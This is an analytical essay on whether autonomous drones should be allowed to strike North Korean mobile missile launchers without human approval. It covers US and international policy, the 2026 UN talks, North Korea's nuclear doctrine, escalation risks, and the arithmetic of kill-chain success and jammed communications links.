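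These officials review types of weapons rather than individual strikes. Once they approve a drone, whether it may attack an unexpected launcher depends on the commander's orders and the rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the directive and are usually secret.

### What the Pentagon says and what it may change

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. But Horowitz writes that the directive contains no such requirement and that its drafters intentionally left the words out.

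The two accounts may use "loop" differently. Horowitz points out that in every operation someone authorises the use of force and approves the mission. If the official meant this, the commander who sent the drone into the valley was in the loop. If the official meant that someone confirms each target, the statement describes a stricter practice than the directive requires, and the Pentagon could change that practice without rewriting the directive. Horowitz would rather drop the language of loops, because it suggests continuous oversight that even many ordinary weapons lack.

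In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy. The Pentagon had not released a new text by 27 September, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), and none seems to have become public since. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days and explain it, but it need not make that notice public. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can assess, and they cannot tell whether a revision would make it easier or harder for a drone to strike on its own.

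Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to reduce human involvement. Horowitz told NOTUS that the revision itself worried him less, because armed forces want weapons that work reliably. But he said Congress could usefully write a requirement for human judgment into law.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would require systems to allow human supervision, let people intervene or end an attack, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

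The supervision requirement could determine whether a drone may keep attacking after it loses radio contact. On a strict reading, it would have to stop, because nobody could supervise it. On a looser reading, it could continue as long as it carried the equipment needed for supervision, even if North Korean jamming had made that equipment useless. The records would help investigators work out why a drone had struck a timber lorry, but they would not prevent the strike.

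The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The committee also recommended a robotics and autonomous systems command, whose duties would include training and doctrine. This command could shape how freely commanders use launcher-hunting drones, although permission to attack would presumably still come through the rules of engagement. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it, before the September deadline.

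The draft bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and since 2022 the United States has promised in its nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop for decisions about nuclear use. Both concern America's own nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a drone from dropping a conventional bomb on a North Korean launcher that might be carrying a nuclear missile.

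### The positions of other governments

South Korea could clearly use a drone that strikes launchers quickly, but it does not seem to have published a rule on whether a weapon in its Kill Chain may strike without human approval. Its position in the United Nations talks has been close to that of the United States. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and Poland in proposing draft articles based on existing law. The articles would have banned autonomous weapons that forces could not use lawfully and required precautions for the rest, but they would not have required a person to approve each strike.

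China set out a narrower ban than its general statements might suggest. Its 2022 working paper for the talks described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that strikes only vehicles matching a launcher profile, with fixed software and a working recall signal, lacks at least three of those features. The paper described "acceptable" weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. A drone that has lost its radio link does not clearly fit either group, because nobody can suspend it but it may still be attacking only launchers.

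Russia argues that existing law governs these weapons. Under that view, a drone could strike an unexpected launcher whenever the attack met the ordinary legal tests. Russia also wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia, North Korea and Belarus cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024. North Korea has not joined the convention under which the talks take place.

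The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. President Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

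An unwritten promise is hard to apply to a drone searching for a mobile launcher. A commander who approves a target profile and a valley to search is certainly "involved" in a military decision, but governments have argued for years about whether the drone is still "under human control" two hours later, with its link jammed. Until the two countries write down what they agreed, each can claim that its own practice complies.

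### The expert group's report

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons there since 2017. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report setting out possible elements of a future agreement. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough but thinks the report's description of autonomous weapons leaves important questions open. The description covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target with no human operator involved, where this "results in loss of life".

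A drone falls outside this description if an operator approves each launcher on a screen. It probably falls within it if a commander only approved a target profile that morning, because nobody is operating the drone in any ordinary sense when it picks the vehicle. The description only identifies the weapons to which any new rules would apply, so fitting it would not make the drone illegal. The sensible reading of the phrase about loss of life is that it covers a drone able to kill a launcher's crew even when the crew are elsewhere, but the wording leaves this open to dispute.

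Networks make the description harder to apply. Suppose a radar satellite spots a long vehicle, software on the ground labels it a launcher, and a drone destroys it without anyone approving the attack. The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination. According to Sari, this wording suggested that a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. The satellite might then have been excluded if the drone could attack without it. The September version requires only that the components be "operating together", which may include the satellite and the software. The group's chair said the meaning had not really changed, but Sari doubts this. If Sari is right, governments might have to legally review a satellite or data system that is not itself a weapon.

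#### The wording that disappeared

Yu cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats led a heavy rewrite of the text during the last 15 hours of negotiations. The session was closed to outside observers, and the cameras were off. The United States and Russia each reportedly brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deleted passages reportedly required that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, that their use take ethical considerations into account, and that a human review AI-selected military targets before an attack.

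This account rests on anonymous sources, and neither government responded to the newspaper's questions. The ICRC's August comments on a July draft of the report support part of the account. The ICRC listed a requirement that autonomous weapons be adequately predictable and reliable among the passages worth keeping. That safeguard was therefore in the text a few weeks before the final session, though it is less certain who removed it.

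For launchers, the deletion of human review is the most important change. Read plainly, such a rule would have prevented the drone in the valley from striking by itself, because the drone selects the launcher and nobody reviews that choice. Removing the rule leaves the matter to national policy but didn't loosen the American rules, since the 2023 directive still has its own requirements for human judgment and testing, some of them similar to the deleted clauses. American diplomats seem to have been unwilling to make comparable standards international. Verity Coyle, a Human Rights Watch adviser, told the Post that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines when it wants to preserve a technological lead.

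### The November review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, but gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed.

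| Stage | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
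| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the text shown at 2 a.m., and delegates heard that its team had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States had argued for voluntary norms. The expert group now has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

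Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" given the consensus rule. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The outcome does not yet change the rules for a drone over North Korea. The convention is unlikely to produce a new treaty rule on the question before the end of 2028, and either Russia or the United States could still block one. Løvold concludes that governments which want binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and obtained a treaty in 1997. But the United States, Russia, China and both Koreas, the countries most likely to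 hunt launchers or own them, have never joined it.

### The Red Cross proposal and the crewed launcher

The Red Cross wants governments to add two rules to the expert group's text. The first would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts of the text, including the one from December 2025, contained the second rule, but it was no longer there by July.

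Both rules depend on what triggers the weapon, regardless of who is killed. A drone triggered only by the shape of a launcher therefore falls outside the ban, but small changes to its target profile could bring it within the ban.

| What the profile matches | Likely result under the two rules |
| --- | --- |
| The shape of a launcher, crewed or empty | Lawful, within the other limits |
| A soldier running from a launcher | Banned |
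| A long vehicle with several people working around it | Probably banned, because the people help to trigger the strike |
| A commercial fuel tanker filling a missile | Outside the permitted targets, because only its use makes it military |
| A launcher disguised as an ordinary lorry | Military by nature, but a profile that fits it would also fit civilian lorries |

The third case is difficult for engineers. A crew working around a vehicle with its jacks down is good evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, and a drone that used this evidence might attack fewer lorries by mistake. But under the proposed wording, using it could make a permitted weapon forbidden. Negotiators could avoid this by allowing a drone to treat the presence of people as a reason to hold fire but not as a reason to attack.

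The Red Cross treats human targets differently partly because surrender is hard to recognise, but it also fears that police forces would adopt weapons designed to hunt people, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. A weapon designed to hunt launchers is less useful for such purposes, although someone could presumably retrain its software. On 3 December, two weeks after the conference, the organisation's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. If the objection is that no machine should decide who dies, it is hard to see why it does not also apply to attacks on launchers with crews inside. The distinction between people and launchers makes more sense as a way of reducing mistakes, because a launcher remains a military object for the whole search,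 while a person's legal protection can change in seconds.

The Red Cross's other limits, which would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and under supervision, would restrict hunts for mobile launchers more than either of these two rules. The organization observes that most autonomous weapons in use already operate where civilians are absent, that many are fixed in place, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. A drone could come close to that practice while watching the mouth of a military tunnel with a working link, but not over a public road after losing its link.

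## The risk of nuclear escalation

A drone that destroys a mobile missile launcher may have destroyed a nuclear missile. The launcher's owner then has to work out whether the attacker plans to destroy its other nuclear missiles. A weak state may depend on those missiles to deter invasion by a much stronger enemy, so losing a single launcher could alarm it far more than losing a tank. Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons without distinguishing launchers from other military vehicles.

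### Second strikes and the pressure to fire first

A state has a second-strike capability if it could suffer a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. When two enemies both have this capability, neither can gain much by attacking first. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* credits this balance with persuading the United States and the Soviet Union to rely less on pre-emption in their war plans. Counterforce, which aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them, threatens the balance. Conventional weapons can be used for counterforce, because a drone's bomb can wreck a missile on a lorry.

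A state whose launchers are threatened is under pressure to use them before it loses them. If it has 50 launchers and expects 20 to survive whatever the attacker does, it can wait to find out what is happening. If it expects none to survive, waiting could leave it with no way to retaliate, so it may act on a false alarm.

This pressure is easy to overstate, because firing first would bring the retaliation that the missiles exist to prevent, and losing them might be the smaller disaster. South Korea's defence ministry promised "an overwhelming response" to any attempt at nuclear use (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). The pressure is strongest when leaders believe that the enemy means to overthrow them anyway. They might then fire short-range nuclear missiles at airfields and ports to slow an invasion, and keep their long-range missiles to threaten American cities. North Korea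 seems to have practised for something like this. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han 2026) describes exercises that simulated nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command posts across South Korea, while the long-range missiles were meant to make Washington hesitate to intervene.

### How one strike could escalate

Suppose tension on the peninsula is high but nobody has fired. A South Korean commander gives an autonomous drone a target profile for short-range launchers and sends it to a valley with permission to strike any launcher that has raised its missiles. The drone finds a match and destroys it. The commander believed launchers in that valley carried conventional missiles, but this one had a nuclear warhead.

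Officers in Pyongyang lose contact with the crew. Unlike the commander, they know what the launcher was carrying, but they don't know that the commander gave the drone a narrow order or that nobody chose this particular launcher. If drones are also flying over other valleys, or jamming has cut other radio links, the officers may see the loss as the first sign of a much wider attack.

The leadership might then order other launchers out of tunnels whose entrances the enemy could collapse, and some crews might raise their missiles so they can fire quickly. From above, this would look like preparation for an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* makes the general point that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate. The drones over the neighbouring valleys already have permission to strike launchers with raised missiles. The first strike therefore produces more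 targets, which the drones can destroy without anyone in Seoul deciding to widen the attack.

North Korea's leader might fire at this point, or delegate launch authority to officers who could fire if they lost contact with the capital. Delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war, some of them poorly informed about events. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that delegation could increase the chances of a catastrophic miscalculation.

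The attacker can also make the opposite mistake, taking a conventional launcher for a nuclear one and hurrying to destroy it. The owner, knowing the missile was conventional, sees an unprovoked opening attack. Hunting Chinese launchers could lead to both mistakes. Beijing refers to some of its shorter-range weapons as "nuclear and conventional dual-use missiles", according to *ONN's Nuclear Risk Reduction Approach for the Korean Peninsula*, by Open Nuclear Network.

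Strategists distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something escalatory without meaning to, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately but does not know that the enemy will consider the act escalatory. The strike in the valley was a case of inadvertent escalation, because the commander wanted launchers of that kind destroyed. It would have been accidental if a navigation fault had sent the drone into the wrong valley. Better testing can prevent many accidents, but a drone that works perfectly can still cause inadvertent escalation.

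Escalation could also stop at any of these steps. The officers may assume that a radio has failed, or the leader may decide to wait. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation. Russia also did not respond with a nuclear strike after a deliberate attack in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But Russia still had hundreds of missiles in silos, on launchers and at sea, so it could retaliate against a nuclear attack. North Korea has far fewer missiles, so losing some would weaken its ability to retaliate much more.

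### What North Korea has said it would do

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 threatens automatic nuclear war in narrower terms than summaries often suggest, but its wording is looser on other points.

Under North Korea's automatic clause, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if the "command and control system over the state nuclear forces is placed in danger" by a hostile attack, as translated in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. Losing a launcher would not trigger the clause, because it concerns the command system. Jamming the links between the launchers and Pyongyang might come closer to triggering it.

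Davenport quotes the law's reference to an "operation plan decided in advance", so "automatically" could mean that officers carry out orders they already hold, not that a computer fires the missiles. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, kept a person in the process. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion, checked for a link to the leadership and, if the link was dead, passed launch authority to a junior official in a bunker. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* does refer to an "automated nuclear strike system" in North Korea, and interprets it as an answer to South Korea's plan to retaliate against the North's leaders, but there is no public description of any machinery behind it.

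A separate list sets out the conditions under which North Korea may use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on its leadership or nuclear command. Another could cover attacks on launchers. Davenport quotes this condition as a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" that is "judged to be on the horizon". CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* describes it as a lethal attack on important strategic targets that has happened or is imminent.

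A base for intercontinental missiles is surely a strategic object. A lone short-range launcher might be one if it carried a nuclear missile, but neither version is clear on this. North Korea would not have to decide whether the launcher qualified before using nuclear weapons, because the law also allows their use for "taking the initiative in war".

The law therefore permits a nuclear response to a strike on a launcher but does not promise one. Davenport doubts that a law passed by a largely symbolic legislature would stop the government from changing its policy. The law probably serves more as a warning than a constraint, and the warning is partly aimed at plans to hunt launchers. Lincoln Daily News reported that Kim Jong Un cited South Korea's Kill Chain at the time as a sign that the situation was deteriorating.

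#### The 2026 constitution

North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026, and South Korea released a copy in May. The North published the full text in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). The text matches the version South Korea had obtained, according to Korean press coverage cited in *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

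Article 89 gives Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, command of the nuclear forces. In the translation printed by the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), the chairman "may" delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. The institute's commentary uses "should" instead, which would make delegation closer to an instruction than an option. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), like the translation, reads the article as giving Kim a choice.

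Some reports in May went further. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* quoted a supposedly updated provision that repeats the 2022 law's automatic clause almost word for word, but the translation of Article 89 contains no such sentence. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* has a similar headline, but the article says that Kim can delegate the authority.

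Analysts also disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation. According to 38 North, it very probably just publicises wartime plans that have existed for years. The second view seems more likely, since the 2022 law already provided for a strike when the command system was in danger.

Article 89 does not give launcher crews permission to fire on their own, but the Institute for the Study of War explains why mobile launchers make it attractive to delegate that authority. Crews that hide in remote places may lose contact with the capital, and could not then join a retaliation that only Kim can order. An enemy that hunts launchers and jams their radios gives Kim more reason to delegate.

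### Peacetime, crisis and open war

In peacetime, a raised missile is nearly always part of a test or an exercise. North Korea tested missiles on 3 and 12 October 2026, and Cole reports that South Korea's military called the first launch a protest against a South Korean test. Suppose crews raise a missile 100 times a year for tests and exercises, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a real attack, which would begin with 50 raised missiles. Attacks would then account for an average of 0.5 raised missiles a year, so only about one raised missile in 200 would be a sign of war. A drone on peacetime patrol with permission to strike raised missiles would almost certainly hit one raised for a test or exercise.

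That would not necessarily start a war. In September 2026 a landmine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Investigators found that the mine was North Korean, but the North denied responsibility, and the incident led to a diplomatic dispute. Destroying a launcher and its crew inside North Korea would be much more serious, however, and South Korea could hardly deny sending the drone.

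The choice is hardest in a crisis, before anyone has fired. A raised missile is then more likely to mean an attack, and a fast strike might save a city. But North Korea's leaders are also watching for a first strike, and their whole force is still intact and at risk. A person deciding whether to strike can weigh intercepted orders and messages between governments, which the drone cannot see. If, an hour after take-off, the two governments agree to pull back their forces, a drone that has lost its radio link will still be following its original orders.

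Once missiles have been landing on South Korea for several days, the North expects its enemies to hunt launchers and learns little from one more strike. The danger then comes from cumulative losses. Suppose North Korea has 200 short-range launchers of one type, and 20 of them carry nuclear missiles. A hunt that destroys half of the 200 will also destroy about ten of the 20, even if the attacker wants only to stop conventional fire. Because the nuclear and conventional launchers look the same, a commander could not write a target profile that spared the nuclear ones. The attacking government might want to pause before the losses became intolerable to Pyongyang, but with autonomous drones it would have to issue a recall, and every drone would have to receive it.

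The campaigns in Iran offer little guidance here, because Iran had no nuclear missiles to lose. If North Korea had already fired a nuclear missile, fear of provoking the first nuclear strike would no longer be a reason to hold back, and each launcher destroyed could save a city. Faster decisions would help most in that situation, although Pyongyang might still have its largest weapons in reserve.

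### Why destroying every launcher is so hard

The earlier calculation for finding all of 50 launchers also applies to destroying them. If the outcomes are independent, then for n launchers:

chance that none survives = (chance of destroying each one)^n

For an even chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need about a 98.6% chance against each.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
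| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 98.6% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

These figures are the chances of completing the entire kill chain. If that chain has three equally reliable steps (finding, recognising and hitting the launcher), each must succeed about 99.5% of the time to reach 98.6% overall. No published test of recognition software on vehicles in new surroundings has shown a success rate close to 99.5%.

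Treating each strike as independent is unrealistic, because a single factor can save many launchers at once. Thick cloud may cover half the country, or a new kind of net may fool every drone running the same software. Once the first launchers explode, other crews will take cover, so later strikes will be harder.

Shared causes of failure can make the attack more likely to destroy every launcher, but also more likely to leave many. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the attacker's intelligence is excellent, giving it a 98.6% chance of destroying each launcher. In the other 20% of cases, the intelligence has a hidden flaw, such as a tunnel network missing from the map, which cuts that figure to 56%. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is now about 40%, and if the flaw exists, about 22 survive.

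This may be the most dangerous case for a president, because a 40% chance of complete success is high enough to be tempting and peacetime exercises may never expose the flaw. A fleet of identical drones makes this pattern more likely, since a decoy that fools one probably fools them all. Human crews' mistakes vary more, at least when the crews are working from different information.

### Limiting damage or provoking an attack

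Supporters of counterforce can argue that a strike is worthwhile even if it misses some launchers. If North Korea is going to fire anyway, every missile destroyed on the ground is one fewer to intercept. If 50 launchers fire one missile each and missile defences stop 80% of them, ten get through. With only five launchers left to fire, one gets through. The ability to destroy launchers might also deter an attack, because a leader who expects to lose most of the force has less to gain by threatening to use it.

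Two well-known articles argue that such attacks are more feasible than many strategists assumed. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015), argues that American intelligence had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles more successfully than scholars recognised. Lieber and Press's 2017 article points to more accurate weapons as well as better sensors. If the articles are right, a small state cannot assume that its launchers are safe merely because they move.

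Critics reply that the owner will adapt. It can build more launchers, scatter them, delegate launch authority or plan to fire sooner. In the example with 50 launchers and a 90% chance of destroying each, doubling the force to 100 raises the average number of survivors from five to ten. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter concluded in 2016 that the United States should not seek this kind of damage-limiting capability against China, partly because it would add to the pressure to escalate in a crisis. North Korea is still expanding its nuclear stockpile, and Han cites estimates that it can produce material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year.

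The two sides are partly talking about different moments. Destroying launchers limits damage most clearly after the enemy has decided to fire, while the threat of destroying them raises the risk of escalation earlier, when the enemy is still deciding. An attacker cannot easily gain the benefit without creating the risk, because it has to build and exercise the force in peacetime. The argument for limiting damage is stronger against a state as small as North Korea than it was against the Soviet Union, because destroying a few missiles could remove a large share of the arsenal. But North Korea's leaders would also need to lose fewer missiles before they started to fear for their ability to retaliate.

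### What autonomy adds to better sensors

Much of this danger would exist even if a person approved every strike, because a satellite that tracks launchers continuously threatens a second-strike capability. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that machine learning would contribute to counterforce mainly by sorting data to locate and track launchers, but doubts that it can easily do this fast enough for a disarming strike.

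Autonomy shortens the time between spotting a launcher and striking it. Suppose that each of 50 launchers is in the open for ten minutes and that a drone spots every one, which is very generous to the attacker. In the earlier timing example, removing the three-minute human decision raised the chance of stopping such a launcher from 60% to 90%. The average number that escape falls from 20 to five. Losing 15 more launchers would make the owner much more afraid, but the attacker would still have almost no chance of stopping all 50 in a disarming strike.

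Autonomy also removes the queue for human decisions. If 50 launchers appear together and ten teams share them, at three minutes per decision, the teams need 15 minutes to get through them all. Better sensors would lengthen the queue by finding more launchers at once, whereas autonomous drones could strike all of them together. Counterforce depends on simultaneous attack, so removing the queue may matter more than saving three minutes on a single target. An army could hire more teams instead, but it would have to keep them trained and ready for a war that might not happen.

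The drawback of letting a drone attack missile launchers autonomously is that it removes a person who might doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles with the "highest" confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even and reported a malfunction. Petrov was judging a warning rather than firing a weapon, and another officer might have believed the warning. But he could consider whether the report made sense, while a drone that matches a launcher to a target profile does not take into account why the launcher is there.

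The launchers' owner may respond by automating too. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that states which fear for their second-strike capability will accept riskier uses of automation, while secure states have less reason to. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation could also strengthen nuclear threats. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to consider a Russian invasion of Estonia, with different nuclear threats from Moscow. Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones, and some evidence, though not entirely consistent, suggested that automated launch made a threat even more credible or effective.

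The public also thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not. The experiments tested how British people react to Russian threats, so they are only indirect evidence about what Kim would do if drones were hunting North Korean launchers. They do suggest that a leader might find an automatic launch system useful for bargaining as well as for revenge.

Automation can also calm a crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that good warning systems could reassure leaders that no attack is coming and give them more time to decide. A drone that only watches a missile base could do this for South Korea by showing that the launchers are still inside. It would not reassure North Korean officers who see it overhead, because they cannot inspect the software and orders that determine whether it may strike without human approval.

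## The arguments for and against allowing it

A government that accepts the risk of escalation, for instance because missiles are already landing on its cities, must still decide whether its drones may strike a launcher without human approval. Scharre (2014), in *Reflections on the Chatham House Autonomy Conference*, reports that most attendees at a London meeting seemed to think an autonomous weapon could be lawful in a few circumstances. One of Scharre's examples is a hunt for mobile launchers carrying nuclear missiles. Millions of lives might be at stake, and the alternative might be to use nuclear weapons, so a commander could easily judge before launching the autonomous weapon that destroying the launchers justified the danger to civilians.

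A fuller argument for permission runs as follows:

1. A launcher that is about to fire may kill many people.
2. It stands in the open for only minutes.
3. In those minutes, the drone's link to a human may fail or be too slow.
4. The drone's software can identify the launcher well enough.
5. The strike would be lawful and its risks acceptable.
6. Commanders should therefore permit the drone to strike without a human decision on that launcher.

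The argument works only if all five premises are true of the same launcher at the same moment.

### The stakes and the minutes

A missile can kill many people without a nuclear warhead, as the Scud that hit the barracks in Dhahran did. But a drone will also find launchers that are empty, on their way to repairs, or taking part in an exercise. In peacetime, nearly every raised missile is being tested, so the first premise is most likely to be true when a war has begun and the missile has been raised.

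High stakes can also justify too much. Take a missile that would kill ten people on average, and a lorry whose destruction would kill two. On a simple count of civilian lives, a strike is worthwhile if:

10 × chance of a launcher > 2 × chance of a lorry

This is true whenever the chance of a launcher exceeds about 17%. It is therefore true of the country-wide search described earlier, in which 18% of the flags were right. A hundred strikes would save about 180 people and kill about 164. If there were also a 1% chance that the missile carried a nuclear warhead that would kill 100,000 people, the drone could destroy about 500 lorries for every launcher and still be expected to save more people than it killed.

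Few people would accept that, and supporters of allowing these strikes don't have to. They can argue that the stakes determine how much danger to bystanders is acceptable around a launcher, but that the drone still needs good evidence that the vehicle is one. This position seems better. A raised missile may justify acting with somewhat more doubt, but the size of a launcher's warhead is not evidence that a vehicle parked under trees is a launcher.

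On the second premise, a short exposure is a reason for quick decisions, which people can sometimes make. In the earlier example of a launcher exposed for ten minutes, removing the three-minute human decision raised the chance of stopping the missile from 60% to 90%. If the commander has settled everything beforehand except what the vehicle is and who is near it, an operator might need only thirty seconds, which would make the chance 85%. Faster procedures would then provide most of the benefit of autonomy while a person still makes the decision.

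The gap is wider against a very quick crew. If the launcher is in the open for only two minutes and the drone's weapon again takes one minute to arrive, waiting thirty seconds for a human decision lowers the chance of stopping the missile from 50% to 25%.

### Losing the link

Autonomy makes a weapon less dependent on communications, which an enemy can disrupt. Jammers block a radio signal by flooding the receiver with noise. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team, found the team's standard drones "highly susceptible" to jamming. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow expects military communications satellites to be among the first targets in a war between major powers. He also notes that satellite capacity limits how many remotely piloted drones a force can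 fly at once. Breaking Defense (2022) quotes a US Army robotics official at a Paris arms fair: "The more autonomy you have, the less communications you need."

A jammed link may still carry something, however. The most data it can carry depends on its bandwidth, which is the range of frequencies it uses, and on the strength of the signal compared with the noise:

data per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

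Atherton's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* describes CODE, a DARPA programme that developed software for drones in jammed areas. Its designers had to assume that a drone could send no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, about as much as a telephone modem in the 1990s. Scharre told Atherton that this might be enough for a snapshot every other second, which implies about 100,000 bits per snapshot. An approval or a refusal needs far less, perhaps 200 bits with a code that proves who sent it. The table applies the formula to a link with a bandwidth of one megahertz.

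| Noise compared with the signal | Most data per second | Time to send a snapshot | Time to send a yes or no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1,000,000 bits | 0.1 seconds | Almost none |
| 100 times stronger | 14,400 bits | 7 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1,000 times stronger | 1,440 bits | 69 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 10,000 times stronger | 144 bits | 12 minutes | 1.4 seconds |

Real radios fall short of these limits, and a skilful jammer can do more than add steady noise. Even so, jamming that makes video impossible can leave more than enough capacity for a yes-or-no message.

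#### Relays and short bursts

A relay aircraft can recover much of the lost capacity. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so an aircraft 10 km from the drone receives a signal 100 times stronger than a station 100 km away. If the jamming is the same at both, the relay moves the link from the bottom row of the table to the second row, and a snapshot takes seven seconds instead of twelve minutes. In a mountain valley, a relay overhead may also have the only clear line of sight to the drone. But the relay has to survive, and Iran shot down slow drones near its launch sites.

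In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, Watling advises armies to expect constant disruption and to build networks that degrade gradually and predictably. He recommends several kinds of network, including one that would pass small amounts of data very reliably between nearby units and another that would send sensor data over the horizon by whatever radio, satellite or other carrier is working.

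A drone can also limit its transmissions to short bursts. On a good link, sending a snapshot takes a tenth of a second, which gives the enemy little time to detect the signal or locate its source. The drone can then wait for the answer without transmitting. To block every burst, a jammer has to transmit all the time, which reveals its position.

Orders to the drone need only 200 bits, but they are often harder to protect from jamming than the pictures it sends back. The drone may be close to the enemy's jammers, while the receiver for its pictures may be far behind the front.

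None of this guarantees contact. The enemy may have destroyed the satellites and the relay, or the drone may be deep in a gorge. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, writes that a data link could have solved the main problem with LOCAAS, the American munition built to find missile launchers, but would also have raised its cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

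#### What a yes is worth without a picture

An operator who receives a snapshot can roughly check the drone's identification of the target. On a worse link, the drone may be able to send only a line of text with a position, a time, the label "launcher" and a score. The operator cannot tell from this text whether the software has misidentified a crane as a launcher.

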